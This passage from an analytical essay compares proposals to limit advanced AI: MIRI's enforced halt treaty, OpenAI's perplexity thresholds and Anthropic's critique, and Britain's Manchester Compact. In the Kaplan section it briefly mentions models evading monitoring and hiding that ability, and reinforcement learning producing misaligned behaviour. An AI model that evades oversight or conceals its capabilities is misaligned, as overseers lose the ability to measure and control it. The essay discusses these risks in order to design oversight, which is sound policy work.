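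Better training methods would weaken these limits, as they do California's compute threshold. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about 10^22 after 80 months, which the unmonitored cluster could perform in roughly two weeks. The agreement would therefore also control or ban research on more efficient AI chips, training spread across many sites, and methods that greatly improve general-purpose models. It would allow narrow applications such as medical diagnosis.

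Research is much easier to hide than a data centre. Each country would have its own agency to enforce the rules, and inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers. They might catch a large secret programme but could easily miss a few people with a good idea and a laptop, so the restrictions on research would probably slow it rather than stop it.

A country suspected of cheating would have five days to answer an inquiry. If the coalition's Executive Council confirmed a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. The agreement would also authorise narrowly targeted cyber or military attacks on facilities used in attempts to build superintelligence, either in an emergency or after other measures had failed. The council would review whether each attack had been necessary and proportionate.

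At first the council would consist only of the United States and China and would act unanimously, including when approving short-notice inspections. If that rule applied even when one of the two was the suspect, that country could block its own inspection. The earlier draft had a 15-member council that could approve inspections by majority vote, but neither power seems likely to accept inspectors it can't refuse. MIRI relies partly on both countries' spies to make up for blocked inspections.

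One objection to the military clause is that a false alarm could start a war between nuclear powers. MIRI replies that a state that feared extinction might attack anyway, and that inspections and a dispute procedure would give it something else to try first. This is a reasonable argument for inspections but a weaker one for authorising force in advance, because an ambiguous electricity reading might then seem to give a state legal grounds to attack.

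### Limits measured by perplexity

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for building smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show it had sufficient safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

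As a shared yardstick, Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads the word "Water" and has to predict the rest of "Water boils at 100 degrees", one word at a time. It gives the four correct words probabilities of 1/8, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Its perplexity is the product of these probabilities raised to the power of minus one over the number of words:

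(1/8 × 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/4)^(−1/4) = (1/256)^(−1/4) = 4

On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, so lower scores are better. Developers usually report the natural logarithm, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. They call it the pretraining loss when they measure it after pretraining, the first training stage, when a model learns to predict a huge amount of text.

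*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) had proposed the measure eight days earlier and published OpenAI's own scores, even though they would help competitors. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, the drop from GPT-3.5's score to 0.70 corresponds to a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.0.

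OpenAI got the scores by testing 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, so companies that wanted to set a limit at 0.70 would have to agree on it quickly.

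Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which included Anthropic's loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives the details of his reply.

First, loss does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, while o3 scores 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

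Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, because a developer could adjust the training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. Limiting only pretraining would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

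Comparing companies would be difficult even if nobody cheated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 760. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their average losses are 0.76 and 0.95, and a rule covering models with an average loss below 0.80 would apply only to the first. An independent tester could make the comparison fair by averaging over characters and using a text that no developer had seen. A fair comparison would not solve the problems Kaplan describes.

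Pachocki can fairly answer part of this criticism, since Kaplan himself describes Pachocki's proposal as limits based on loss and other measurements, not loss alone. Kaplan would add a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The two agree on more than their exchange suggests, but the extra measures bring back the testing problems that perplexity was supposed to avoid. For example, a model that is good at evading monitoring may also be good at hiding that ability.

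Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't yet specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. In principle, a limit that moves can still stop a developer whose safeguards aren't ready, but Downes is right in practice until the companies choose a number and let someone else measure it.

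### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants governments to agree first on the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He had announced in September that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to broker an AI agreement (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November he named the plan the Manchester Compact and added detail.

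EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) describes a compact whose requirements include human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. The British government also wants countries to keep AI working for humanity's benefit. So far the compact has no inspectors and no capability threshold that would trigger its requirements. A breach would come to light mainly if a country or company reported its own incident or an independent tester found the problem.

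Almost any government could sign such a text without changing much. Like "human oversight", "human control" could mean anything from careful review to routine approval. Compliance with the compact would be much easier to check if, for example, operators of powerful systems had to show an outside inspector once a year that they can shut those systems down within a set time.

The compact's defenders can point to the Bletchley summit, which produced a similarly general declaration but also led to Bengio and colleagues' reports. A declaration can lead to institutions that do more than the declaration itself. MIRI's route to a binding halt also starts with a modest joint promise, in which the United States and China agree not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The compact might serve as a similar first step, but only if someone has planned what comes next.

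### If AGI proves safe, or a major state stays out

The proposals differ most in what people would lose by adopting them if AGI turned out to be safe, and in how well they would work if one of the leading AI powers did not take part.

| Proposal | Cost if AGI proves safe | If one major state stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute tiers | Loss of general, autonomous AI until someone can prove it safe; narrow tools remain | Its companies can train AGI at home but not sell it in member countries |
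| MIRI agreement | Loss of most further progress in general-purpose AI, perhaps for decades | A delay of months or a few years, unless the others can cut off its chips |
| Altman–Brockman limits | A delay at each threshold, which depends on how fast safeguards improve | Cautious companies may fall behind and demand looser limits |
| Manchester Compact | Paperwork and some slower decisions | A weaker norm, though members can still report and test |

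If safe AGI were worth $1 trillion a year, a six-month wait at a threshold would lose $0.5 trillion, and a 20-year halt would lose $20 trillion and any cures AGI might have found in that time. The Future of Life Institute argues that narrow tools could provide almost all the benefits. AlphaFold supports this view in biology, but people expect much of AGI's value to come from work that changes from day to day, where narrow tools are least useful.

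Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks, including the loss of America's lead in AI, leaks of sensitive information during inspections, and some new ways for authoritarian rule to arise. They consider these acceptable because even a 10% chance of extinction is far above the risk other industries tolerate. Anyone who rejects that probability, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, will also reject this tradeoff.

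A halt also needs a way to end, but the coalition couldn't observe whether AGI is safe if nobody had built it, so it would have to rely on theory and on experiments with weaker systems. Fundamental changes to the agreement would require the council's consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in place after the other was satisfied that AGI would be safe. A state that no longer wanted to wait could withdraw with 12 months' notice, and during that time the coalition could act to ensure that the state didn't keep the capacity to build superintelligence.

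Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries that nobody enforced elsewhere might extend that to a couple of years. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a mixed precedent. It probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea left. *If Anyone Builds It* considers a single superintelligence as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange, so by that standard a similar record for superintelligence would be a failure.

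The Future of Life Institute replies that uncontrollable AGI would threaten the country that built it more than any rival could, so every state has a selfish reason not to build it. This argument works only if the state's leaders believe AGI would be uncontrollable. Leaders who think their own engineers can manage it have an incentive to build it, and they would have even more to gain if every other country had stopped.

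*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a more limited answer about China from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He argues that the United States has other ways to slow China down, and that its lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. This argument supports a short delay at a threshold, or the coordinated emergency slowdown that Hassabis's standards body might arrange. It can't support a halt of decades, because no lead lasts that long.

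Longer limits on training would depend on verification that rivals can trust. In MIRI's staged plan, the United States and China would test verification methods together while they negotiated the limits. They could begin with a few data centres that each country had declared. A trial would commit neither country to a halt, and it would help show whether inspectors can tell training from ordinary use.
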